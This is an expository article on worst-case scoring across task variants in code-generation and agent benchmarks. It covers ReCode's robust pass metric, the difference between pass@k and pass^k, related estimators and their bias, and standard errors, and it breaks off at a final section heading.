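# Worst-case scoring over task variants in agent and code-generation benchmarks

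## What it means to score a task by its worst variant

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check on each answer. Usually each task has one version, and the main score is the share of tasks the model gets right. Some benchmarks instead include several versions of each task, which differ in wording, surrounding code, or details such as names and numbers, and count the task as solved only if the model succeeds on all of them. This is called worst-case scoring because the model's result on a task is its result on the version it handles worst. Such benchmarks exist for code generation, where a model writes a program from a description, and for agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps by calling tools or operating software.

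*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a robustness benchmark for code generation, provides a simple example. The researchers gave the code model CodeGen-16B-mono the opening of a Python function named `remove_lowercase`, with a one-line description and three examples. Given "PYTHon", the function should return "PYTH". The model completed it correctly, with code that keeps the capital letters and joins them. The researchers then changed only the function's name, from snake case (words joined by underscores) to camel case (words run together, with a capital at each join), making it `removeLowercase`. This time the model wrote code that converts the whole string to lower case, so "PYTHon" becomes "python". Most programmers would treat the two prompts as the same request, but a benchmark that included only one of them would record a success or a failure depending on which name it used.

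### Tasks, variants and repeated runs

A *task* is one item of a benchmark, a problem together with its criterion for success. A *variant* is one version of a task. The prompts with `remove_lowercase` and `removeLowercase` are *equivalent variants* because they specify the same behavior and have the same tests for success. A *template variant* keeps the kind of task and changes the particulars. "Refund order 310 to Ms Ortiz" and "Refund order 87 to Mr Lund" could come from one template, but the correct final state of the shop's database differs between them, so each needs its own check. A *repeated run* is another attempt at the same variant. The input doesn't change, so only randomness in the model or its environment can make the outcomes differ.

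Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls one attempt at a task a "trial". Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call it a "sample". They distinguish samples from "instances", which are data points that each have their own user intent, system prompt and context. Under this definition, a reworded task would presumably be a new instance, even though it poses the same problem. The distinction matters because a hundred runs with the name `remove_lowercase` would give a precise estimate of how often the model solves that prompt, but its success rate with `removeLowercase` would still be unknown.

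### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks with four equivalent variants each, and a model attempts every variant once.

| Task | Variant 1 (original) | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 |
| D | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

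The *average score* is the share of all variant attempts that succeed, which is 13 of 20, or 65%. The *worst-case score* is the share of tasks on which the model succeeds on every variant. Only A and B meet this condition, so the score is 2 of 5, or 40%. The *agreement rate* is the share of tasks on which the variants either all succeed or all fail. Task E also counts here because all its variants fail, so the rate is 3 of 5, or 60%.

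Task E shows why agreement should be kept separate from success, since the model gets perfect agreement there by failing every variant. If a later version of the model also failed task C on all four variants, its average score would drop to 50% and its worst-case score would stay at 40%, but its agreement rate would rise to 80%. A rising agreement rate is therefore an improvement only if it doesn't come from more consistent failure.

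An ordinary benchmark, which uses only the original wording, would report 80% for this model. Each of the other three wordings gives 60%. The worst-case score is only 40%, lower than the score for any single wording, because C and D fail on different variants. The table doesn't show why D fails twice. The wording may cause the failures, or the model may solve D about half the time however it is phrased. One attempt per cell is not enough to tell which.

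### Any success or every success

Readers may confuse scores over variants with two common measures for repeated runs. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu summarize the first as "Can retries rescue the task?" and the second as "Is success consistently reproducible?" The two measures are identical when k = 1 but diverge quickly as k increases. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the agent's chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is above 98%.

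The second measure, pass^k, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It measures reliability, which matters because a customer-service agent cannot make several attempts and let the customer keep the best. Like a worst-case score over variants, pass^k requires every attempt to succeed, but it keeps the task's text fixed. All k attempts start from the same user prompt and database, and the conversations differ because of random sampling in the agent and the simulated user.

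The ranking of two agents can reverse depending on whether a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds or only when every attempt does. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave agents 250 code repositories with planted security flaws to find and repair, and let each agent try every task four times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 138 tasks, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 with 132. Claude Opus 5.5 had a clearer lead on pass@4, which counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, with 79.2% against 72.8%. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, with mixed outcomes on 44 tasks against 66 for Claude Opus 5.5, but part of that consistency came from tasks it never solved, of which it had 68 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 52.

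Consistency measures often deliberately give high scores to consistent failure. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define outcome consistency over repeated runs so that a task gets full marks if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds exactly half the time. This definition is sensible for measuring reliability separately from capability, but a high value does not show that the agent succeeds at the task.

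### Earlier uses in language and vision tests

The all-variants rule is older than its use in code generation. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied it to models that answer questions about pictures. People wrote three rephrasings of each of 40,504 questions, and annotators then removed rephrasings that were ungrammatical or changed the question's intent. The paper's consensus score is the share of all k-question subsets of a group of four in which the model answers every question correctly. This is an average over the group at k = 1 and becomes the worst-case score at k = 4, which Shah and colleagues describe as "all-or-nothing". MUTAN's score fell from 56.68% at k = 1 to 32.76% at k = 4. Pythia, a version of which had won the field's 2018 challenge, scored 39.49% at k = 4.

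In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the same rule to test items that experts had edited slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs face to face becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". A model earns credit for a contrast set only if it is right on the original and on every edit. On the image-and-caption dataset that includes this example, the model they tested was right on 76.4% of the original items, 61.1% of the edited ones and 30.1% of the complete sets. The researchers also tested themselves on four datasets. They did about as well on edited items as on originals in two of them and 3 to 7 points worse in the other two, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the models' losses.

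These are closer to template variants than to equivalent ones, because the edits target the point where the correct answer changes. They expose a fault that rewording cannot. A model that ignores the edited word gives the same answer to every variant, which would look like consistency across paraphrases but must be wrong at least once when the correct answers differ. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a failure shows the model is wrong somewhere near the original item, but a clean pass cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same limit applies to any worst-case score, which covers only the variants somebody thought to include.

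*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), a multiple-choice test for models that take both images and text, scores each question by its worst variant to guard against guessing. Its procedure, CircularEval, asks a question with n choices n times, moving the choices along one place each time so that the right answer appears under every letter. The model must answer correctly every time to pass. In the paper's example, a model counting the apples in a picture answers correctly under three of the four orderings and so fails the question. Random guessing gets about 25% of four-choice questions right in a single pass but only about 0.4% under this rule, and a model that always answers "A" falls from 25% to zero. One weak model, OpenFlamingo v2, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. Lucky guesses are much less likely to produce programs that pass tests, so code-generation benchmarks need a different reason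 to use the rule.

### Why require every variant, and why not

Scoring a task by its worst variant reflects the position of the user, who types one request in their own words and never sees what the model would have done with another phrasing. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent untrustworthy for real traffic if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, add that it is unrealistic to expect users to master prompting, and that even researchers could not tell in advance which wording would go badly. They gave seven models the original wording of each query and ten paraphrases, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' answers with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.86% with the best wording of each query and 9.38% with the worst. Wordings that were bad for one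 model were seldom bad for the others. Even among the three Llama models, the same paraphrase was worst for all three on only about 2% of queries.

Those models are old, and the spread may be much narrower in current ones. Some of the spread would also appear even if wording had no effect, because noise alone would pull the lowest of eleven results below the average. The bad wordings were also hard to predict, which matters more here because it rules out simply telling users what to avoid.

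Still, the user's position does not fully justify the strict rule. If a user's phrasing amounts to a random pick among the four variants in the table above, the chance of success is 65%, the average score. The worst-case score of 40% is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds with all four variants. A company that puts an agent in charge of refunds may well care about the worst-case score, since a customer who uses a bad phrasing may not get another try. That score is less useful to a programmer who can read the output, run it and rephrase the request.

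The strict rule loses detail. Task C, with three successes out of four, and task E, with none, both count as zero, so a model that improved from E's record to C's on every task in a benchmark would still score zero. Liu and colleagues stop at the first failure to save computation, which loses more detail because the average score and the agreement rate can no longer be calculated from the record.

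It is less clear whether stricter scoring gives a better comparison between models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compares single-pass, averaged and all-correct scoring of multiple-choice questions with rotated options. It finds broadly the same model rankings under single-pass and all-correct scoring, and concludes that a single pass, which takes less computation, is enough for a fair comparison. But rankings that broadly agree can still differ at the top, where readers of a leaderboard look first. In results from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4v and Qwen-VL-Max tied at 85.1% when each question came up once, with InternLM-XComposer2 third at 83.8%. Under CircularEval, InternLM-XComposer2 led with 79.1%, ahead of Qwen-VL-Max at 76.4% and GPT-4v at 74.3%.

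The rule also gets stricter as the number of variants grows. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of how well models understand Japanese comics, applies CircularEval to questions with up to seven choices, where the original had at most four, so a model may have to answer the same question correctly in seven orderings. For questions with more than four choices, *MangaUB* therefore adds a second score, which counts a question as correct if the model's most frequent answer across the orderings is right. Under a similar majority rule, task C would pass but task E would still fail.

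## How the score depends on the number of variants and relates to consistency

How far a worst-case score falls as variants are added depends on how the model's failures are spread over the tasks.

### The mean of a power

Suppose each task has a large pool of variants, and the benchmark's designers draw s of them at random and run the model once on each. Let q be the model's success rate on a task over the whole pool. The draws are independent, so the model passes all s variants with probability qˢ. The expected worst-case score, W, is the mean of qˢ over the tasks. A task with q = 0.9 contributes 0.90 when s = 1, 0.59 when s = 5 and 0.35 when s = 10.

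Because q is at most 1, qˢ never rises as s grows, so W doesn't either. Going from s variants to s + 1 lowers each task's expected score by qˢ(1 − q), the probability that the model passes the first s variants and then fails the next one. This probability cannot grow with s, so on average each added variant lowers the score by no more than the one before it. As s grows, qˢ approaches zero for every task with q below 1 and stays at 1 for the others, so W approaches the share of tasks on which the model never fails.

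The five-task example in the previous section behaves this way. Averaged over every choice of variants, the score is 65% with one variant, 53% with two, 45% with three and 40% with all four, so the drops are about 12, 8 and 5 points. The pattern holds only for this average. If the designers start with variant 2 and add variant 4, the score stays at 60%, because the same two tasks fail under both variants. Adding variant 3 then lowers it by 20 points. When a benchmark adds kinds of variant in a fixed order, say renamed functions first and rewritten descriptions later, a late addition can therefore lower the score more than an early one.

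### The same average can give very different scores

The average score does not determine W. The table shows four models that all average 80% but whose failures are spread differently.

| How success rates vary over tasks | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8 on every task | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
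| Beta(0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| q = 1 on 80% of tasks, q = 0 on the rest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Under Beta(8, 2) most tasks have success rates fairly close to 0.8. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2) most tasks are near 1 and most of the others near 0. For a given average, the expected score is lowest when all tasks have the same success rate (first row) and highest when each task's success rate is either 0 or 1 (last row).

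*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) argues for a worst-case score on multiple-choice questions because models with the same average can differ in consistency. An average of 0.5 could come from a model that answers the same half of the questions correctly in every ordering of the choices, or from one that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in any ordering. With five random orderings, the first model would have a worst-case score of 0.50 and the second about 0.03.

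For a Beta distribution the expected score is a simple product:

W = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + s − 1)/(α + β + s − 1)

Each factor is the probability of passing the next variant, given that the model has passed all the earlier ones. The first factor is the average score. If q varies between tasks, each pass is evidence that the task is easy for the model, which raises the chance of another pass. Under Beta(8, 2), one pass is weak evidence and raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.82. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), it raises the chance to 0.90, because a task with one pass probably has q near 1. If every task has q = 0.8, a pass gives no information about the task, so the chance stays at 0.80.

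*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies the formula to failures instead of successes, to estimate the chance that all the short attempts in a set fail on a mathematics problem. The researchers fitted α and β for each model by maximum likelihood, using its success counts on 57 problems. The same method would work for variants, given the number of passes on each task.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives a power law for repeated failure. Swapping successes and failures shows that, for large s, the worst-case score falls roughly in proportion to s raised to the power −β. Doubling a large number of variants therefore cuts the score by about 75% under Beta(8, 2) but by only about 13% under Beta(0.8, 0.2). Both curves approach zero because a Beta distribution puts no tasks at exactly q = 1, but the second would need more than 40,000 variants to fall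 to 0.10. Measuring a curve up to ten variants therefore gives very little information about the share of tasks on which the model never fails.

### Evidence from repeated runs

The same algebra applies to repeated runs of one fixed prompt, where q is the success rate on that prompt and the mean of qᵏ over tasks is pass^k. Such runs provide the best data on how success rates vary across tasks.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a test environment for agents, and a benchmark of 507 office tasks built on it. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. An agent talks to a simulated user and works through software tools. It succeeds only if the final records match the intended state exactly, with no unrelated record changed. Thirty tasks also check the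 agent's final message. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in none | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on more than three times as many tasks. It also failed all 20 runs on 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra's success rates are close to the all-or-nothing row of the earlier table, while Kimi-K3 passed almost every task at least once.

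Training can move a model between these patterns. Milletarì and Kundu tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on this benchmark before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing similar tasks. Its average rose in all five domains, with the largest gain in the bank's IT support, from 47.9% to 62.4%. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed, while pass^k improved more, so the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

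The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) can describe much of this variation in a single number. It is the share of the variance in individual pass-or-fail outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and 1 if every task is all or nothing. For two attempts at each task, the expected all-pass score is M² + ICC × M(1 − M), where M is the average score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs from 0.59 to 0.95 for different models on a code benchmark. These models were closer to all or nothing than Beta(0.8, 0.2), which has an ICC of 0.50. If their success rates followed Beta distributions with a mean of 0.8, five attempts would give all-pass scores between about 0.65 and 0.78. But those figures are for repeated runs at one temperature setting. A model that is sensitive to wording would have a lower ICC across variants and a lower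 worst-case score.

### Agreement, disagreement and bounds

Taking the tasks that fail on every variant out of the agreement rate leaves the worst-case score:

worst-case score = agreement rate − share of tasks failed on every variant

In the five-task example this is 60% − 20% = 40%. Agreement also depends on s. Under random drawing, its expected value is the mean of qˢ + (1 − q)ˢ, which falls as variants are added. Agreement rates from benchmarks with different numbers of variants are therefore no easier to compare than worst-case scores.

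With exactly two variants there is also a direct link to the average. A task on which the variants disagree contributes one half to the average score and nothing to the worst-case score. Every other task contributes equally to both, so

worst-case score = average score − ½ × disagreement rate

In the five-task example, the first two variants have an average score of 70% and disagree on one task in five, so the worst-case score is 70% − 0.2 × 50% = 60%. With more variants, the average pass rate on the tasks with mixed outcomes replaces the 50%. Over all four variants, the average score is 65%, and two tasks in five have mixed outcomes with an average pass rate of 62.5%, so the worst-case score is 65% − 0.4 × 62.5% = 40%.

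Rabanser and colleagues give each task an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is its observed success rate over repeated runs. If p were the true rate, this would equal twice the chance that two runs agree, minus one. With few runs, the score is too high on average. A task that succeeds half the time should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome. With one run, every task would score 1.

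If a paper reports only the average score M and the number of variants s, the worst-case score W must still lie within

1 − s(1 − M) ≤ W ≤ M

The upper bound holds because a task that passes every variant contributes fully to the average. W equals M when every task that fails one variant fails them all. The lower bound holds because each failed attempt can remove the credit for at most one task. With T tasks there are Ts(1 − M) failed attempts, so at most that many tasks can lose credit, and exactly that many do when no two failures are on the same task.

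These bounds are useful only when the average is high. An average of 99% over five variants puts W between 95% and 99%, and an average of 95% over four puts it between 80% and 95%. An average of 80% over five puts it anywhere between zero and 80%. For W to be near zero, nearly every task would have to fail on exactly one of its five variants, and chance would spread the failures less evenly than that. If the variants are random draws, the expected worst-case score is at least Mˢ, or 33% in this case. This doesn't hold for variants of fixed kinds, because each task might fail on just one wording, and that wording might differ between tasks. Scoring each kind separately gives a tighter upper bound, because W cannot exceed the lowest of those scores.

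### τ-bench and the unbiased estimator

In practice q is unknown, and researchers have to estimate its powers from a limited number of attempts. The usual estimator comes from *τ-bench*, the 2024 customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimator is the share of all sets of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. It is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true qᵏ. The benchmark's score is the mean of these estimates over tasks.

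*τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. To succeed, an agent must leave the database in the single correct final state and tell the user any information they needed. The best agent in the original paper used GPT-4o and succeeded on 61.2% of retail attempts and 35.2% of airline attempts. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. These results are now old, but they show that raising the average success rate to the eighth power can greatly underestimate pass^8. If every retail task had a success rate of 61.2%, pass^8 would be only 2%. The measured value was much higher because success rates varied widely between tasks. For example, retail tasks that required more database changes were harder.

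The runs were also not exact repetitions. The researchers set the agent's temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 and the simulated user's to 1, so much of the variation between runs probably started with the user's phrasing. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, too, the opening request is fixed and later user messages vary. Repeated runs of a conversational task therefore include some rewording, although nobody controls or records it as a set of variants.

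For worst-case scoring, n becomes the number of variants, c the number the model passed, and k the number s at which the score is wanted. The result is the average worst-case score over every possible choice of s variants from the n. Benchmarks of different sizes can then be compared. If one has ten variants per task and another has four, the first can be scored at s = 4. The calculation needs only the number of passes on each task, but this count isn't available if testing stops at the first failure. The calculation also can't give a score for s larger than n, so estimating a ten-variant score from four variants requires an assumption about how success rates vary, such as a Beta distribution. Using the same number of variants doesn't make them equally difficult, and four renamed functions could give quite different scores from four rewritten descriptions.

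### The plug-in estimator and its bias

The simpler alternative is the plug-in estimator, (c/n)ᵏ, which raises the observed success rate to the power k. Li and colleagues prefer it because the unbiased estimator is zero whenever c is smaller than k. With k = 20, for example, a task with 5 successes in 20 runs and a task with 15 both score zero. But when k is more than 1, the plug-in estimator is too high on average for any task with a true success rate strictly between 0 and 1. It amounts to drawing k runs with replacement from the n recorded ones, so the same success can count several times. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing a run is not the same as observing a new one.

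In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 16.8% chance of eight successes in a row. The plug-in estimate is also 16.8%, but only because the observed success rate equals the assumed true rate, so the match doesn't show that the plug-in estimator is better. The following table shows the results when an agent with a true rate of 80% repeats the ten trials many times.

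| Successes in 10 trials | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| **Average** | | **16.8%** | **28.7%** |

The unbiased estimator averages 16.8%, the true value, although no single experiment gives an estimate near it. The plug-in estimator gives the true value when the agent gets exactly 8 successes, but it averages 28.7%, almost 12 points too high. On one task, either estimate is nearly useless because its standard deviation is about 30 points. Over 100 such tasks, the random error shrinks to about 3 points, but the plug-in estimator's bias stays at almost 12. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so the unbiased estimator is the better choice unless n is much larger than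 k.

The bias is visible in Li and colleagues' results. At k = n = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs. GPT-5.4 passed 128 of 507 tasks every time, or 25.2%, but its reported pass^20 is 30.6%. The corresponding figures are 13.4% and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, and 45.6% and 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which has fewer tasks with mixed results. Claude Opus 5's reported 47.53% matches 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula, even though the paper describes all the values as plug-in estimates. The comparison with the other models is therefore slightly unfair to Claude Opus 5, though it leads on either measure.

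A confidence interval does not correct for this bias. The 95% interval that Li and colleagues report for GPT-5.4's pass^20 runs from 26.7% to 34.5%, which excludes the unbiased estimate of 25.2%. The interval measures how much the plug-in estimate would vary with a different sample of tasks, not how far its average is from the true value.

### Standard errors

Running a model on several variants of each task produces a lot of data, but the attempts on one task are not independent evidence about the model's performance on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's framework separates the sources of uncertainty. For T tasks with n runs each, the variance of the average score is

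(variance of success rates between tasks + average of q(1 − q)/n) / T

The first term comes from sampling only some of the tasks that could have been in the benchmark, and only adding tasks reduces it. The second term is random variation within tasks, which shrinks with more runs.

They illustrate the difference by simulating 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error of the average was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 outcomes as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, almost three times too small. Adding runs would shrink the incorrect figure further, even though the benchmark would still have only 20 tasks. The intraclass correlations from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* limit how much more runs can reduce the variance of the average. Even unlimited runs can remove at most 41% of it if the correlation is 0.59, and at most 5% if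 the correlation is 0.95.

The standard error of a worst-case score is easier to calculate, since each task contributes a single pass or fail. For a score W on T tasks, it is √(W(1 − W)/T) if the tasks are independent draws from a larger population. A score of 40% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a 95% interval extends almost 10 points to either side. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. Adding variants does not make the estimate more precise, as adding runs does for an average, because it changes the quantity being estimated. When s is smaller than the number of variants available, averaging over all choices of s variants does reduce the noise, and the standard error must then be calculated from the spread of the per-task estimates.

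Separate standard errors usually overstate the uncertainty when two models are compared on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) includes the paired approach, which calculates the variance of the question-by-question differences between the models. Suppose one model has a worst-case score of 40% on 500 tasks and another has 45%. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 3.1 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But if the second model passes 35 tasks that the first fails, and the first passes only 10 that the second fails, the paired standard error is 1.3 points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

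All of this assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample. Milletarì and Kundu note that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model, and that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. They also warn about tasks with perfect records. If a task is passed in all 20 runs, the estimated standard error of its success rate is zero, but its true rate could still be below 100%. At a true rate of 95%, 20 successes in a row happen more than a third of the time.

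### Sensitivity to variants or randomness between runs

With one run per variant, we cannot tell whether task D in the five-task example failed twice because of the wording or by chance, and adding more variants would not help. Suppose one model always passes half the variants of a task and always fails the other half, while another passes every variant half the time regardless of wording. If variants are drawn at random and each is run once, both models produce independent fifty-fifty outcomes. Their worst-case scores therefore have the same expected value for every s, and no statistical analysis of those outcomes could tell the models apart. But developers could improve only the first model by fixing its handling of particular wordings.

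Let p be the success rate on one particular variant, so that q is the average of p over variants. The total variance of a single outcome then splits into two parts:

q(1 − q) = variance of p between variants + average of p(1 − p)

One run per variant estimates only the left side. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, has this problem because it ran each model once per item and variant. It assumed that randomness between runs was negligible at nearly deterministic settings, but acknowledged that some might remain, particularly in models available only through a company's interface. It therefore treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in creative output came from repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt.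 That share may well differ for tasks with a pass-or-fail check. The paper criticizes research that runs each prompt once for the same problem, and lists Cao and colleagues' study of the worst prompt, described in the previous section, as an example.

In principle, two runs per variant are enough to separate the parts. The chance that two runs of the same variant both succeed is the average of p², and for two different variants it is q². The difference is the variance of p between variants. In the example above, the model that depends on wording passes the same variant twice with probability 0.50 and two different variants with probability 0.25. For the model unaffected by wording, both probabilities are 0.25. A single task gives a very noisy estimate of the difference, but averaging over many tasks makes it usable.

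A less resource-intensive control is to run the original wording as many times as there are variants. Suppose a model has an average score of 80%, passes the original wording in all five runs on 61% of tasks, and passes all five variants on 45%. Since five attempts without any change of wording give 61%, the remaining gap of 16 points measures the effect of the variants, provided that the original is no easier than a typical variant. If the original is easier, part of the gap comes from a difference in average difficulty, which will be visible in the average scores. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses this kind of design, with 20 runs of the original and 20 runs of variants for each task, but compares average success rates.

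*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applies the control to MASTER, its method for generating variants that make a model fail. The researchers sampled two small models on the original questions as many times as MASTER had queried them. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, but MASTER's variants raised it more in every setting. The researchers then ran the variants that had caused failures five more times, and accuracy on them stayed low. This second check matters whenever variants are selected because the model failed on them, since some of those failures will be due to chance and won't recur on another attempt.

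More runs separate randomness from differences between variants, but they cannot show whether wording alone causes those differences. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which divides variance between items, prompt variants and repetitions, requires every variant to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. A variant that accidentally changes the task would fail on every run, and the calculation would count those failures as sensitivity to wording.

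## ReCode and its robust pass metric for code generation

ReCode, the benchmark behind the `remove_lowercase` example, applies worst-case scoring to two older sets of Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974). Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a docstring, a short English description that usually includes a few examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and unit tests check whether it works. Code generation suits the all-variants rule because nobody has to judge whether the programs written for two variants mean the same thing, even when they are quite different.

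### How ReCode makes its variants

Wang and colleagues generate variants automatically, with transformations in four categories. They describe "over 30" transformations, though their tables list 28.

| Category | Transformations | Example | Versions per task at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 (7 random) | "Write a function" becomes "Wrihe a function" | 38 |
| Function name | 6 (5 random) | `find_char_long` becomes `discover_char_long` | 26 |
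| Code syntax | 6 (5 random) | a `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop | 26 |
| Code format | 6 (1 random) | the docstring becomes lines of comments | 10 |

The docstring transformations introduce typing errors, stray spaces, misplaced capitals, synonyms and changes of tense. One of them, back-translation, paraphrases the text by translating it into German and back. The function-name transformations make similar changes to the name and update it wherever else it appears in the prompt. ReCode first parses the program and protects the names of its functions, variables and types, because moving characters around in a phrase like "Create a list a[][]" could produce nonsense.

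Changes to syntax and format need some code to work on, so ReCode adds the first half of the reference solution to the prompt, and the model has to finish it. The syntax transformations switch the type of a loop, swap the two sides of a comparison (`a<b` becomes `b>a`), rename the most common variable in one of three ways, or insert *dead code*, which is a block that never runs, such as a loop with zero repetitions. The format transformations change tabs, blank lines and line breaks, or turn the docstring into comments.

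Some transformations change the correct continuation as well as the prompt. If a transformation renames the variable `i` to `b`, the model must keep using `b`. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same Amazon laboratory, calls such transformations "context-sensitive". The tests stay the same, so the prompts count as equivalent variants.

ReCode runs each random transformation with s different seeds to produce s versions of a prompt. The other ten transformations are deterministic and produce one version each, whatever the value of s. Seven of the docstring transformations are random and three are deterministic, so at s = 5 a docstring has 7 × 5 + 3 = 38 versions. All four categories together have 100. The number of distinct prompts is somewhat lower because different seeds can produce the same version, as when a program has only one loop to switch.

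"Worst case" in ReCode means the worst of a random sample of variants, so a deliberate search could find worse ones. Wang and colleagues chose not to search for the wording that defeats a particular model because such attacks take more computation and it is hard to keep their results natural. They also released a fixed set of transformed prompts so that researchers can test later models on the same variants.

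### The robust pass metric

Robust pass adapts pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate pass@k, researchers have the model write n programs for a task and count how many are correct, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of k-program subsets of the n programs that contain no correct program.

ReCode keeps this formula but changes what counts as an attempt. Take one task with s variants. The model writes n programs for each variant, so there are n × s programs in all. The first program for every variant belongs to round 1, the second to round 2, and so on. A round passes only if all s programs in it pass the tests. If r of the n rounds pass, the task's score is

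RobustPass_s@k = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the mean over tasks.

Suppose there are three variants and five rounds, and two of the rounds pass. At k = 1 the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. At k = 2, three of the ten pairs of rounds contain no passing round, so the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. At k = 4 the score is 1, because only three rounds failed and any four include at least one that passed.

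ReCode's main results use a single round, with n = k = 1. RobustPass_s@1 is then simply the worst-case score.

A round consists of s separate programs, one for each variant. With more than one round, the grouping is arbitrary, because nothing connects the third program for one variant with the third program for another. Wang and colleagues' lecture slides nevertheless describe the metric as the chance of finding at least one "robustly correct" generation among k. Suppose a task has two variants and two programs for each, and one program of each pair is correct. The score at k = 1 is 0.5 if the two correct programs fall in the same round and zero if they fall in different rounds. The average over both groupings is 0.25, the product of the two success rates. At k = 1, multiplying the success rates of all the variants gives a less noisy estimate from the same data.

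### Why more rounds soften the rule

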